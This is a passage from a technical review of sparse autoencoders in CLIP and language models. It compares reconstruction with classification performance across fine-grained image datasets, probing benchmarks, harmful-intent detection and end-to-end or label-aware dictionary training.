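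This is the clearest support for the claim, but two other fine-grained datasets did not follow the pattern. On pets, TopK lost 22% of CLIP's accuracy and Sparsemax 3%, slightly less than on ImageNet. On dishes, the losses were 34% and 4%, about the same as on SUN397. ImageNet includes roughly 120 dog breeds, so the SAEs had many examples from which to learn the differences between them. Satellite images have broad classes such as forests and rivers, yet Sparsemax lost 16% of CLIP's accuracy on them. The loss may therefore depend more on how well the training images covered a subject than on how similar its classes are.

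The same explanation fits the SAE that Chatzoudis and colleagues trained on three datasets together, where birds made up fewer than 4% of the training images. VS2 with this SAE lowered accuracy on birds by 2.95 points for ViT-B/32 and 5.84 for ViT-B/16. On datasets the SAE had never seen, accuracy for ViT-B/32 fell by 6.30 points on aircraft but also by 6.01 on the broad scenes of SUN397, and it rose slightly on flowers and dishes.

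This SAE's FVU of 1.93 on birds also needs careful interpretation. Pictures of similar things have similar activations, so the variance that FVU divides by is small. If activations for the bird images had a quarter of the variance of those for CIFAR-100, the same squared error would give four times the FVU.

### Backbones trained for the task

CLIP was trained on captions of every kind, which put little pressure on it to represent the differences between gulls strongly. Those differences should be easier for an SAE to extract from a backbone trained on the species themselves. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison. A concept bottleneck model first predicts properties that people can name, then uses only those predictions to choose a class. Mechanistic CBM takes its concepts from an SAE trained on the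 network being explained.

De Santis and colleagues trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on each of two networks, pruned the latents that were rarely active, and ran the original classifier on the reconstructions. The networks were about equally accurate at their own tasks. A ResNet-18 identified the 200 bird species of CUB-200 with 76.67% accuracy, and a ResNet-50 identified the 1,000 classes of ImageNet with 76.15% accuracy. The classifier kept 98.41% of its accuracy on birds and 96.60% on ImageNet, so in this comparison the gap was smaller, not larger, for the fine-grained categories.

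They also measured the recovered loss,

1 − (L(x̂) − L(x)) ÷ (L(0) − L(x)),

where L is the classifier's cross-entropy loss on the reconstructions x̂, on the original activations x, or on activations set to zero. By this measure the birds did worse, at 89.40% compared with 97.63% for ImageNet.

Loss can change while accuracy stays the same because loss also depends on confidence. If a classifier gives the right species a score of 4 and another species a score of 0, it assigns the right one a probability of 98%. If the reconstruction shrinks the scores to 2 and 0, the probability falls to 88% and the loss rises from 0.02 to 0.13, but the prediction stays the same. The L1 penalty tends to cause this kind of shrinkage. So the SAE on birds may have weakened the evidence for the right species without often putting another species ahead of it.

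The choice of images may have contributed to both results. De Santis and colleagues took their validation images from the training split and used pretrained backbones, so each backbone had probably already learned from those images. A network that has memorised a photograph tends to be very confident about it. An error in the reconstruction then rarely changes the prediction, but even a modest fall in confidence raises the loss by a large proportion because it started near zero. The SAEs also differed. The one for birds had 512 latents for 512 dimensions, with about 8 active at a time, and the one for ImageNet had 8,192 latents for 2,048 dimensions, with about 39 active.

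De Santis and colleagues compared their Mechanistic CBM with DN-CBM, an earlier method by Rao and colleagues that uses the latents of a general SAE for CLIP directly as concepts. For a fair comparison, they limited how many concepts each model could use. When about five concepts accounted for 95% of the evidence for or against a class, DN-CBM scored 48.12% on birds with CLIP's ViT-B/16, and Mechanistic CBM scored 73.70%. On ImageNet, the scores were 60.23% and 72.18%. The general features trailed by about 26 points on birds and 12 on ImageNet.

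This gap is not clear evidence that fine classes need specialised features, because DN-CBM trailed by even more, 29 points, on a dataset of skin lesions with only seven classes. Lesions are also hard to tell apart, so fineness may still play a part, but medical images are far from what a general SAE is usually trained on. Mechanistic CBM also classifies from the outputs of a new layer rather than from the SAE's latents. GPT-4.1 names the latents and labels images for each concept, and the new layer is trained to predict those labels from the backbone's activations. Its lead over DN-CBM therefore reflects a different backbone and a different dictionary as well as this extra training.

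The limit on concepts explains much of DN-CBM's low score on birds. With CLIP's ResNet-50, DN-CBM scored 38.21% when limited to about five concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) reports that DN-CBM reached 68.38% without such a limit, compared with 72.14% for a linear probe on the raw activations. Most of the information about species was evidently in the latents, but no small group of them contained it. The gap, as defined earlier, was wide at small m and much narrower at large m.

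In the results that Gong and colleagues list, DN-CBM trailed the probe by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, 2.6 on CIFAR-100 and 3.8 on birds. The claim predicts this order, and Balestriero and LeCun similarly found lower alignment for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. But harder tasks also produce more errors. DN-CBM made 11% more errors than the probe on CIFAR-10, 9% more on CIFAR-100 and 13% more on birds, so most of the difference between datasets disappears when the gap is measured relative to the probe's errors.

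Gong and colleagues' own method is not particularly weak on fine-grained classes. It uses an SAE to find candidate concepts, has language models describe them and judge their relevance to the task, and selects a subset that reconstructs CLIP's vectors well. It then approximates each image's vector as a sparse sum of the concepts' text vectors, discards the remainder and trains a linear classifier on the approximation. With ViT-L/14, its accuracy was 84.80% on birds, compared with 84.54% for an ordinary probe, and 62.95% on aircraft, compared with 64.03%. The two were almost equal on dishes and flowers. The method fell furthest below the probe on skin lesions and satellite images, by 1.8 and 1.7 points.

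A sparse reconstruction can therefore keep nearly everything that a linear classifier needs to identify 200 species. This is only indirect evidence about SAEs, because the final dictionary consists of text vectors chosen partly for their relevance to the task, and the method runs an optimisation for each image instead of using an SAE's encoder.

Sharma trained an SAE on a backbone fine-tuned on a narrow category, aircraft. The backbone identified an aircraft's family with 92.2% accuracy. Of the eight latents Sharma examined closely, three had their 50 strongest activations all on one family: the Boeing 737, the Boeing 747 or the Dash 8. So at least some of the SAE's latents captured differences between aircraft families.

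However, setting one of these latents to zero across the whole image lowered the true class's score by only 0.098 on average and changed no predictions. Blurring the area where the latent was most active and the surrounding patches lowered the score by 4.5 and changed 22% of predictions, compared with 4.5% for a random region of the same size. The classifier evidently relied on those parts of the aircraft, but many latents carried the information about them.

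Weak sparsity may be one reason. Sharma averages the squared error over 768 coordinates and the penalty over 8,192 latents, with a weight of 0.01. In the L1 loss given earlier, which uses sums, this corresponds to λ = 0.01 × 768/8,192, or about 0.0009. With such a small penalty, many latents may be active at once, which makes high explained variance easier to achieve and each latent less important. Sharma does not report L0 or the accuracy with plain reconstructions, so we can't tell from the study whether the 0.22% of the variance that the SAE missed mattered to the classifier.

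### Bird attributes spread over several latents

Human annotations are another way to check whether fine distinctions have their own latents. CUB-200 has labels for 312 attributes, such as a striped belly. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared these labels with the latents of SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2. They also did this for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects.

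Each label was first matched to the single latent whose activity best predicted it, as scored by F1. A group of latents was then built for each label, starting with the best match and adding others that covered images the group had missed. The group counted as active if any of its latents was, and it stopped growing when another latent no longer improved the F1. Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly, and one latent is active on 60 of them and on no other images. Its F1 is 0.75. Adding a second latent that is active on 30 of the remaining 40, and on no images without a striped belly, raises the F1 to about 0.95.

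Groups of latents consistently matched the annotations better than single latents did. Similarly, two latents together detected words beginning with L better than one did. Groups also did better on COCO, so the problem is not limited to birds.

A match can also be misleading. If every bird of one species has a striped belly, a latent that detects that species will match the "striped belly" label without representing stripes. To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues created pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute, for instance by changing a plain belly to a striped one. This change should activate the latents matched to stripes and deactivate those matched to a plain belly.

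Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes, and dictionaries of moderate size gave the best balance. Part of the better match is luck, because a coincidental match is more likely with more latents. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an SAE with random weights. The weaker response may not hurt classification, since a latent that responds to one species regardless of edits to its belly may be well suited to identifying that species.

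Errors in the annotations limit how well any latent can match them. De Santis and colleagues note that a single non-expert labelled each attribute in CUB-200 and that some attributes, such as red and rufous bellies, are hard to tell apart. When they had GPT-4.1 label the same attributes, it agreed with the human labels in 69% to 74% of cases, depending on whether it saw the images in a grid or one at a time.

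### Other differences between the datasets

CUB-200 has more similar classes than the general datasets, but it is also much smaller. It has about 6,000 training photographs, compared with 50,000 for CIFAR-100 and 100,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. The SAEs that Chatzoudis and colleagues trained on birds had 3,072 latents, or about two training images per latent, so they may have fitted those images closely without learning features that carry over to the test set. Training an SAE on only 6,000 images from CIFAR-100 would show how much of the effect comes from the size of the training set.

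CLIP also has trouble with species names. Gong and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy with ViT-L/14 was 62.19% on birds and 31.77% on aircraft, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached 84.54% and 64.03%. The difference is 22 points for birds and 32 for aircraft, but only 9 for CIFAR-100 and 11 for ImageNet. The image vectors therefore contain far more information about species and aircraft than the text-based classifier uses. Zero-shot tests may understate what an SAE loses on fine-grained classes, because losing a cue that the classifier does not use would not change zero-shot accuracy.

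Resolution may affect VS2 in particular. CLIP has to enlarge the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-100, which makes them all blurry in a similar way. Whatever the blur adds to every activation becomes part of the average activation, and VS2 subtracts part of that average. Its larger gain on CIFAR-100 might therefore come partly from correcting for blur, which the sharper bird photographs don't need.

The number of classes also matters, because each additional class is another possible wrong answer. This complicates comparisons between CIFAR-100 and CUB-200, but not between CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet, which each have 200 classes.

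### Same images, coarser and finer labels

An experiment could isolate the effect of finer categories by keeping the images, the backbone and the SAE fixed and changing only the labels. The aircraft photographs are suitable because each is labelled with its manufacturer, family and exact variant. Researchers could train one SAE without labels, then train linear probes for each level on the original activations and on the reconstructions. If the gap is larger for fine-grained categories, reconstruction should reduce accuracy more for variants than for manufacturers. Trained probes avoid CLIP's trouble with names. The backbone should not have been trained on any of the three sets of labels; Sharma's network, for example, would favour families.

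The levels still differ in their number of classes, but using subsets with the same number of classes can remove that difference. One task could use ten variants from two or three closely related families, and another could use ten variants from ten different manufacturers, with the same number of photographs per variant. CUB-200 allows a similar comparison between five gull species and five species from unrelated groups.

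Similar classes would probably suffer more from any error, so the experiment also needs the control described earlier, random noise at the same FVU as the SAE. In the gull and tern example, an SAE that loses only the mark has an FVU of 0.25/20.25 = 1.2%, and a classifier then has to guess between the two species in each group, so it is wrong half the time. Noise with the same total variance, spread evenly over the three coordinates, has a variance of 0.083 in each, so a classifier that reads the noisy mark confuses the two species only about 4% of the time. Neither error affects the distinction between gulls and terns. If real SAEs did much more damage than noise, and only to the fine labels, the gap would be larger for fine-grained categories.

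## Evidence from language models

The CLIP experiments cover a few image datasets, but researchers have compared SAE latents with raw activations in language models on more than a hundred classification tasks. A language model computes an activation for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A probe can use either that activation or the latents that an SAE derives from it, and probes on latents have usually done slightly worse. The SAE may have discarded information useful for classification, but it's also possible that the concept involves more latents than the probe uses, or that the SAE was trained on a different kind of text than the tasks use.

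### Sentiment in film reviews

An informal experiment in 2023 used short film reviews and two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The experimenter trained two logistic regressions to tell positive reviews from negative ones, one on the activation of the last token and the other on the latents of existing SAEs. The regression trained on latents consistently had lower test accuracy.

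A reader who ran the code noticed that, in early layers, the probe on latents also did badly on its own training data of about 1,000 reviews. This rules out overfitting, which would have produced high accuracy in training and low accuracy in testing. The more likely cause was that very few latents were active. In the SAE for layer 2, only two were active across the whole dataset, so the probe had two numbers per review. The SAE had been trained to reconstruct activations on general text, so those latents would not necessarily track sentiment.

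In the last layers, hundreds of latents were active somewhere in the dataset, but no more than the roughly 1,000 dimensions of the activations. An SAE that is much wider than its input can therefore give a probe fewer usable numbers than the input does. These SAEs also had large reconstruction errors, which may have contributed to the result.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 datasets of texts labeled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They used Google's Gemma-2-9B, for which JumpReLU SAEs were already available. The probes took their input from the last token at layer 20, where probes on raw activations worked best.

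The SAE probes did not read the whole dictionary. For each latent i, the researchers computed

|mean of zᵢ over positive examples − mean of zᵢ over negative examples|,

kept the k latents with the largest differences, and trained a logistic regression on those. In most experiments k was 16 or 128, out of dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

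Training many SAE probes and reporting only the best test score can make SAEs look good by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who chooses among five methods for classifying raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The practitioner picks the method with the highest AUC on validation data, then measures its AUC on test data. The researchers repeated this with SAE probes among the choices and took the change in test AUC as the benefit of having an SAE. They call this test the "quiver of arrows", with each method as an arrow.

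With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC would fall slightly. An extra option can lower the test AUC because an SAE probe sometimes looks best on the validation data and then does worse on the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several SAE probes at once makes this more likely. But they also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probe still did worse on average.

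In Llama-3.1-8B, with TopK SAEs, the latents did better than raw activations on a few datasets but brought no significant improvement overall.

### Which latents the probe reads

Larger values of k improved the SAE probes on almost every dataset. SAEs with a higher L0 also gave better probes, but dictionary width had little effect. The improvement with k suggests that most of these concepts do not correspond to a single latent. The improvement with L0 is harder to interpret, because allowing more active latents both preserves more of the activation and gives the probe more latents to use.

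Choosing latents by the difference in their mean activations between classes may put faint features at a disadvantage. Suppose one latent has a value of 2 when active and is active on 55% of positive and 45% of negative examples, so its means differ by 0.2. Another has a value of only 0.5 when active and is active on 30% of positive examples and no negative ones, so its means differ by 0.15. The rule ranks the first latent higher, although its AUC is 0.55 and the second's is 0.65. Unlike Fisher's ratio, the difference in means depends on a latent's scale, so it partly reproduces the bias of SAE training toward large features. This matters less at k = 128, where both latents would probably be included.

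Reading only the last token may also disadvantage SAEs if the latent for a concept is active on an earlier word. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on text about biological weapons when they took each latent's highest value over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the share on which SAE probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% with the last token alone to 19.6%. They then gave the baseline all tokens too, using a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily. When both methods could use either the last token or all tokens, SAE probes won on 8.7% of datasets, so more than half of their apparent advantage had come from comparing them with a baseline that used less of the text.

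Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about this research, notes that newer designs reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity, and suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

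### Scarce data, noisy labels and unfamiliar text

A probe on raw activations can find a good direction by itself when the dataset is large and balanced. Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to help more in difficult conditions, where choosing from ready-made concepts might prevent overfitting. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions, although the practitioner sometimes picked one for as many as 40 datasets. With very few examples, most methods scored perfectly in validation and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs, so how often the practitioner picked an SAE probe there is weak evidence of its quality.

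For label noise, they compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression on raw activations, because corrupted validation labels aren't a reliable basis for choosing between methods. The SAE probe did worse on average here too.

CoLA, a dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not, contains natural label errors. The researchers had three large language models judge 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single latent that responds to ungrammatical text agreed with the models' verdicts more often than a probe on 128 latents did, and that probe agreed more often than one on raw activations. All three classifiers were about equally accurate over the whole test set, so the single latent must have done worse on the undisputed sentences. Its advantage was therefore limited to cases where the original labels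 were probably wrong. The models' verdicts are not entirely reliable either, since native speakers in an earlier check disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

SAE probes also performed less well when the test text differed from the training text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, for instance by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the text was translated into French. The latent did not activate on the French phrase.

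Another possible explanation was that SAE probes had relied on latents only accidentally connected to the task. To test this, the researchers had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then removed the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC on the shifted text by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it. They concluded that irrelevant latents were not the main problem, and that even the relevant ones generalised poorly.

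### Detecting concepts with a single direction

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested concepts that should have suited SAEs, because they came from automatic descriptions of SAE latents. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contained each concept, and the test set also included texts designed to mislead a detector. For a concept about river banks, such a text might use "bank" in its financial sense.

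One of the best detectors was also one of the simplest. It computes a direction

w = mean activation over positive examples − mean activation over negative examples

and scores each token by how far its activation lies along w. The score of a text is the highest score among its tokens. The researchers used 144 labelled examples per concept, half of them positive. SAEs were not competitive with this method, which uses the same kind of direction as dense steering in the CLIP experiments. AxBench also compares ways of steering a model's output, where SAEs again did poorly. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that second result, but steering a model towards a concept is a different task from detecting one.

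Some of the failures in detection may come from the descriptions rather than the latents. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A detector that used this latent because of its description would fail to find researchers, even though the latent detects Italian places very well. The comparison is also uneven because labels determine the direction w, while the SAE is trained without them. AxBench therefore shows that labels help to detect a particular concept, but not that the concept is missing from the SAE.

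### Harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing SAEs on a task of more practical importance, using probes to detect whether a user is asking a chat model for something harmful. They worked with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, again at layer 20. The training data combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are text added to make the model comply, and some harmless ones contained harmful-looking text but asked only for something like a word count.

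A second test set used requests from other sources, jailbreaks absent from the training data, and other harmless tasks, such as finding synonyms for the words in a harmful request. The researchers expected sparse probes to do well on this set. If a few latents captured concepts such as danger and violence, a probe that used only those latents would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

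Instead, a linear probe on raw activations did better than probes on latents. Its AUC was 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the second test set. A probe on any single latent could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the second test set. Smith and colleagues got similar results whether they chose latents by the difference in means or by a regression with an L1 penalty, so the choice of latents probably does not explain the failure.

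Because of this result and similar findings by others, the team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. It still recommended SAEs for exploring unexpected behaviour.

### What the SAE loses and what it spreads out

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, which helps to separate lost information from scattered information. The values below show how much lower the AUC was than for probes on raw activations:

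| SAE | Training data | Test data of the same kind | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On test data of the same kind, the reconstructions kept nearly everything a linear classifier needed, so the latents must have kept it too. Single latents therefore failed on this kind of data because the concept was spread over many latents, not because it was lost.

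The drop of 0.048 on the shifted data is substantial. A probe ranks a harmless request above a harmful one in about one pair in a thousand with raw activations, but in about one pair in twenty with reconstructions. The SAE may have kept cues that work only on the training data and discarded a cue that works everywhere. If so, that important loss would not have shown up in measures of reconstruction or of classification on similar data. But the SAE may instead have reconstructed the unfamiliar jailbreaks less accurately.

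Two further tests could separate these explanations. One is to train a probe on the reconstruction errors, x − x̂. If the probe detects harmful intent in the shifted data, the SAE has discarded a cue that generalises. The other is to use the noise control described earlier, with the noise matched to the SAE's error on the shifted data.

The training text explains part of the weakness, as it did for the film reviews. The original SAEs, including those for the chat model, were trained on general text. Fine-tuning them on real chats closed about half of the gap between SAE probes and probes on raw activations. However, it reduced the loss from reconstruction on the shifted data by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. In-domain training may therefore have helped mainly by concentrating the concept in fewer latents.

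Other ways of specialising the SAEs made little further difference. Training from scratch on chats and resetting some latents to make room for new concepts both worked about as well as fine-tuning. Adding the probe's prompts to the SAE's training data did not help significantly. Smith and colleagues caution that their measurements may have been too noisy to detect small improvements.

Smith and colleagues also question whether a perfect SAE would have done better. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and it depends partly on what the data's labelers consider harmful. If so, an SAE could represent the model's features correctly, and still no small set of its latents would be enough for the task. The raw-activation probe would succeed by combining many features. Alternatively, the dictionary may lack some of the relevant features, or its latents may capture them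 imperfectly. The team suspects a mixture of these causes.

These comparisons all compare latents chosen with labels to the whole activation, not to latents chosen for reconstruction, so they don't measure the reconstruction-task gap defined earlier. Kantamneni and colleagues could have added the missing comparison by training a second probe on the k latents that contribute most to reconstructing each dataset's activations.

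Their datasets include questions about countries, US states and the boroughs of New York, so they would also allow a rough test of whether SAE probes fall further behind on finer categories. A larger gap on boroughs than on countries would fit the claim about fine-grained categories. But the names also differ between these datasets, so a better test would keep the same texts and change only the labels, as in the experiment proposed for aircraft.

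### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a latent that classifies well is evidence that SAE training has discovered the feature. They used real activations and trained SAEs in which part of the network stayed close to its random starting values. In the first version, the decoder directions were random and fixed, and only the rest of the SAE was trained. In the second, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the third, the encoder directions were random and fixed, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

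The researchers trained these SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents. For each concept, such as a person's profession or the topic of a news story, they chose one latent or five by the difference in means and trained a probe. The table shows averages over three training runs for the BatchTopK design at layer 12, with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy with one latent | Accuracy with five latents |
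|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 |

With one latent, the frozen decoder scored 0.69 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.72, where chance is 0.5. The difference between them was not statistically significant. The frozen decoder's random directions did follow the covariance of real activations, so they reflected the directions along which activations vary most, but nothing about individual features.

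The random SAEs can do this well because the activations already contain the concepts and the experimenter uses labels to choose the best of tens of thousands of latents. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the direction that separates two classes, and the best of 73,728 random directions reaches about 0.09. That is still a weak match, but real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, which makes larger overlaps more likely.

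Training did make a difference in other settings. At layer 19, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE reached an accuracy of 0.806 with one latent and 0.900 with five, compared with 0.758 and 0.829 for the best frozen version. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons with one latent. The conclusion that frozen SAEs "match" trained ones is therefore too strong for probing in general. But a single-latent accuracy of 0.7 is not good evidence of a learned feature when random directions can produce almost the same score.

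The results also show a clearer difference between reconstruction and classification than most experiments do. The soft-frozen decoder reconstructed activations much better than the frozen one but gave lower classification accuracy, whether the probe used one latent or five. In a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen encoder, explained variance was −0.017, slightly worse than always predicting the average activation, yet a single latent still classified with 65.2% accuracy. This is possible because the probe reads the latent values directly and doesn't use the decoder's reconstruction.

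### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these negative results concern only one use of SAEs, detecting or acting on a concept that is already known, as in probing and steering. They think SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody has specified in advance. For example, a researcher may want to know what makes people click on a news headline. The answer might be something familiar, such as surprise, but the researcher does not know beforehand to look for it. An SAE supplies a list of candidate concepts, and the researcher can then test which of them predict clicks.

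Both negative studies of probing used SAEs to find unexpected patterns in their data. Smith and colleagues discovered from SAE latents that only the harmless examples in an early dataset contained questions, so a probe could have learned to look for question marks. They corrected the data, which probably also made the probe on raw activations more reliable. Kantamneni and colleagues found that in one dataset, text written by a language model usually ended in a full stop, while human text more often ended in a space. But they could reach the same conclusion without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe on millions of tokens and looking at where it responded most strongly. An SAE can still list several patterns separately where a single probe combines them.

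Peng and colleagues concede that SAE probes do worse at classification, which they explain by saying that a reconstruction contains strictly less information than the original activation. That is true in general, but it explains the result only if the missing information bears on the concept. If the SAE discarded only noise, a probe with limited data might do better on the SAE's latents. They also note that some newer studies report better results for SAEs on known concepts, so they do not treat the weakness as permanent.

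The gap between reconstruction and task performance remains even when the relevant concepts are unknown. The SAE was not trained to find concepts that predict clicks, and a concept missing from its dictionary cannot appear on the list of candidates. A researcher can notice when a probe for a known concept fails, but nothing on the list shows that an unknown concept is missing. To check, one could train one probe on the raw activations and another on all the latents, both to predict clicks. If the probe on the raw activations does clearly better on new headlines, the latents have probably lost something relevant, and the best explanation may not be on the list.

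## Using labels when training or selecting features

In most of the experiments so far, researchers used labels only after training the SAE, to choose latents or fit a probe. That is enough when the SAE has spread a feature over several latents, because researchers can use the labels to find which latents to combine, but not when the dictionary has no latent for the feature. A classifier could still recover the lost information if it took the SAE's error x − x̂ as input along with the latents, but nobody could then say which feature it had used.

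A better encoder can activate a latent that wrongly stays inactive, but a missing feature calls for a different dictionary. One way to learn such a dictionary is to add the labels to the training loss, as a second term with a weight μ:

squared reconstruction error + μ × classification loss.

Suppose the mark from the earlier example, which has a value of 0.5 and appears in one of 200 species, is the only thing that distinguishes that species from one other species. A latent for the mark lowers the mean squared error by 0.00125. Without it, a classifier has to guess between two species that make up 1% of the images, so the latent also lowers the average cross-entropy loss by 0.01 × ln 2 ≈ 0.0069. With μ = 1, the latent lowers the combined loss by about 0.0082, which is 6.5 times the reduction in squared error alone. A latent for the background texture still lowers the loss by far more, 1.0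 once the offset supplies the texture's average, but the mark's latent only has to lower the loss by more than the least valuable latent in the dictionary does.

None of this helps if the backbone doesn't represent the mark at all. Fine-tuning the backbone on labelled images might add it, but the SAE would then describe a different network.

### Training on the backbone's output

There is also a way to change the loss without labels. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argued that a feature's effect on squared error may say little about how much the network relies on it. They replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the frozen backbone on it, and compared the resulting output probabilities ŷ with the original ones y. Their end-to-end SAE minimises

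KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖z‖₁,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

For example, suppose the backbone scores class k by wₖ·x and turns the scores into probabilities. A small reconstruction error e then increases the loss by roughly half the variance of wₖ·e across the classes, weighted by their probabilities. An error in the background doesn't affect the loss if it changes every score by the same amount. If the backbone gives two gull species a probability of one half each, an error that shifts the difference between their scores by 1 increases the loss by about 0.125. The same error increases it by only about 0.01 if the backbone is 98% sure of one of them.

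An end-to-end SAE therefore favours the features the backbone uses to produce its output, which may not be the ones that help predict a particular set of labels. In a language model, a feature for harmful intent matters only to the extent that it changes the predicted next token. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so someone would have to supply class names before its output could be compared. The SAE would then learn to preserve CLIP's predictions, including its mistakes about gulls.

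Braun and colleagues compared SAEs that each raised GPT-2 small's loss by about 0.145. The ordinary SAE needed an average of 69.4 active latents, while the end-to-end SAE needed 27.5. Giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much training data did not noticeably narrow the difference. End-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

The pure end-to-end SAE reproduced the output but not the activations, and its errors at later layers were much larger than those of the ordinary SAE. Training it again with a different random seed also produced quite different latents. The SAE may have found other ways to produce the same output, in which case its latents are not necessarily features that the backbone uses. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues trained another version that also had to match the backbone's activations at later layers. This version needed 36.8 active latents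 and increased the loss by a smaller amount, 0.125. Its latents were similar across seeds.

Later work casts doubt on how much of the improvement comes from learning different features. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on squared error for 475 million tokens and added the KL term only for the last 25 million. For Gemma-2-2B, this matched or beat full end-to-end training at all but the sparsest of four sparsity levels. In existing SAEs, a very small correction to the weights gave more than half the benefit of fine-tuning all the weights. Such a small correction should not have helped this much if the ordinary SAEs had been missing many features that the backbone needs. Karvonen concludes that they share a simple, easily removed error.

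A better match to the backbone's output did not reliably improve other tasks either. On SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, the short fine-tuning helped SAEs with an L1 penalty classify from single latents but made it harder to remove a misleading cue by deleting latents. Its effects on TopK SAEs were smaller and inconsistent. SAEs with full end-to-end training did notably worse than ordinary ones on several tests, including feature absorption, even though both raised the language model's loss by similar amounts. Karvonen suspects that the training procedure is part of the cause, because end-to-end training has to process whole passages and cannot shuffle activations from different texts.

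*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes the opposite approach, keeping the SAE fixed and adapting the language model to it. This also reduces the damage from reconstruction, but like fine-tuning a backbone on labelled birds, it changes the model, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to understand the original.

### Classification terms in older dictionaries

Before deep networks became dominant in image recognition, researchers represented images as sparse combinations of learned directions, much as an SAE represents activations. They found that the directions best for reconstruction were not always the best for recognition, so some of them added labels to the training.

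Jiang, Lin and Davis (2013), in *Label Consistent K-SVD*, assigned each dictionary direction to a class in advance. Their method minimises

‖X − DZ‖² + α‖Q − AZ‖² + β‖H − WZ‖²,

with a limit on the number of nonzero entries in each column of Z. X holds the images, D the dictionary and Z the sparse codes. Q contains a 1 wherever a direction and an image belong to the same class, and H contains the class labels. A and W are learned matrices that predict Q and H from the codes, while α and β set the weights of the two label terms.

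All three terms are squared errors, so one can stack X, √α Q and √β H into a single matrix and apply an ordinary dictionary-learning algorithm to it. The labels become extra coordinates for the dictionary to reconstruct. If β is large, those coordinates have high variance, so a code that loses the difference between two gulls has a large reconstruction error.

During training, this approach chooses each code partly to fit the image's label. A new image has no label, so its code has to come from the image alone and may differ from the one it would have had in training. *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2012) avoids this mismatch by always computing codes from the input alone, using sparse reconstruction. The labels enter only through the loss of a classifier that takes the codes as input. Training then adjusts the dictionary so that codes chosen for reconstruction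 also classify well. An SAE can do the same with less computation, since its encoder computes the codes directly and passes gradients back from any loss.

### Prototype-aligned training

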